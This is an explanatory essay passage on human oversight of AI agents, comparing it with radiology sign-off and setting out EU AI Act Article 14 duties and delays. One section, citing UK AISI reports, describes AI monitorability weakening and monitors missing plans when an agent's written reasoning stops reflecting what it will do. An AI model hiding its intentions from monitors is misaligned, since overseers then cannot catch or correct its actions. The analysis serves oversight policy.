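Competence is a more serious difference. Professional sign-off assumes that the person signing understands the work, which is why hospitals restrict who can sign a radiology report. Someone who uses an agent to write software may not be able to write software themselves, and more review time won't help a person who can't recognise a mistake. Tests can partly make up for this, but they only cover the qualities that somebody knew to test. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make long before anyone had verified its long-term effects.

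Even a competent reviewer depends on automatic monitoring to find the right actions, and that monitoring may be getting less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, the institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews and predicted that AI oversight would weaken without effective intervention. By December, the institute's tests of unreleased models showed this happening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

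That finding is a bigger problem for selective review than anything in the studies of radiologists, because reviewers never see the actions that monitors miss. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI system read another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. Monitors that rely on this reasoning become less useful if it stops reflecting what the agent will do. A monitor that reads only actions is less affected, but it may miss plans that the reasoning would have revealed.

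The advantages and disadvantages apply to different kinds of work. Logs, pauses and reversals make agents easier to oversee than radiologists when the work is routine and the reviewer understands it. Agents are harder to oversee when the work is irreversible and the reviewer can't judge it, and in those cases limiting their permissions is safer than improving the review queue.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

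Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that sift job applications or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do and watch for signs that something is wrong. They must also be able to interpret its output, guard against trusting it too much, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The Act applies these requirements as appropriate and proportionate in each case. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

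Article 14 requires individual human confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Since the legislators spelled out this requirement for these systems, they presumably did not mean to require a person to review every action of all the others.

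Article 14 is therefore closer to the second meaning of oversight, the ability to notice and stop harm. But it may still require approval beforehand in some cases. If an agent rejects a job applicant and sends the letter at once, a supervisor who sees the decision a week later may no longer be able to usefully reverse it. The company could comply more easily by making the agent wait before sending the letter.

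Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for assuming, without evidence, that human oversight works, and for not clearly defining what it requires. Standards bodies have to supply much of the detail. A company could give one person a stop button, have them watch 1,000 agents, and argue that it had met the requirement. The requirement that oversight be effective should rule that out, but the Act doesn't specify how many agents one person can supervise.

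These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. An agent that corrects a web shop's tax calculation probably falls under neither annex, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it even then.
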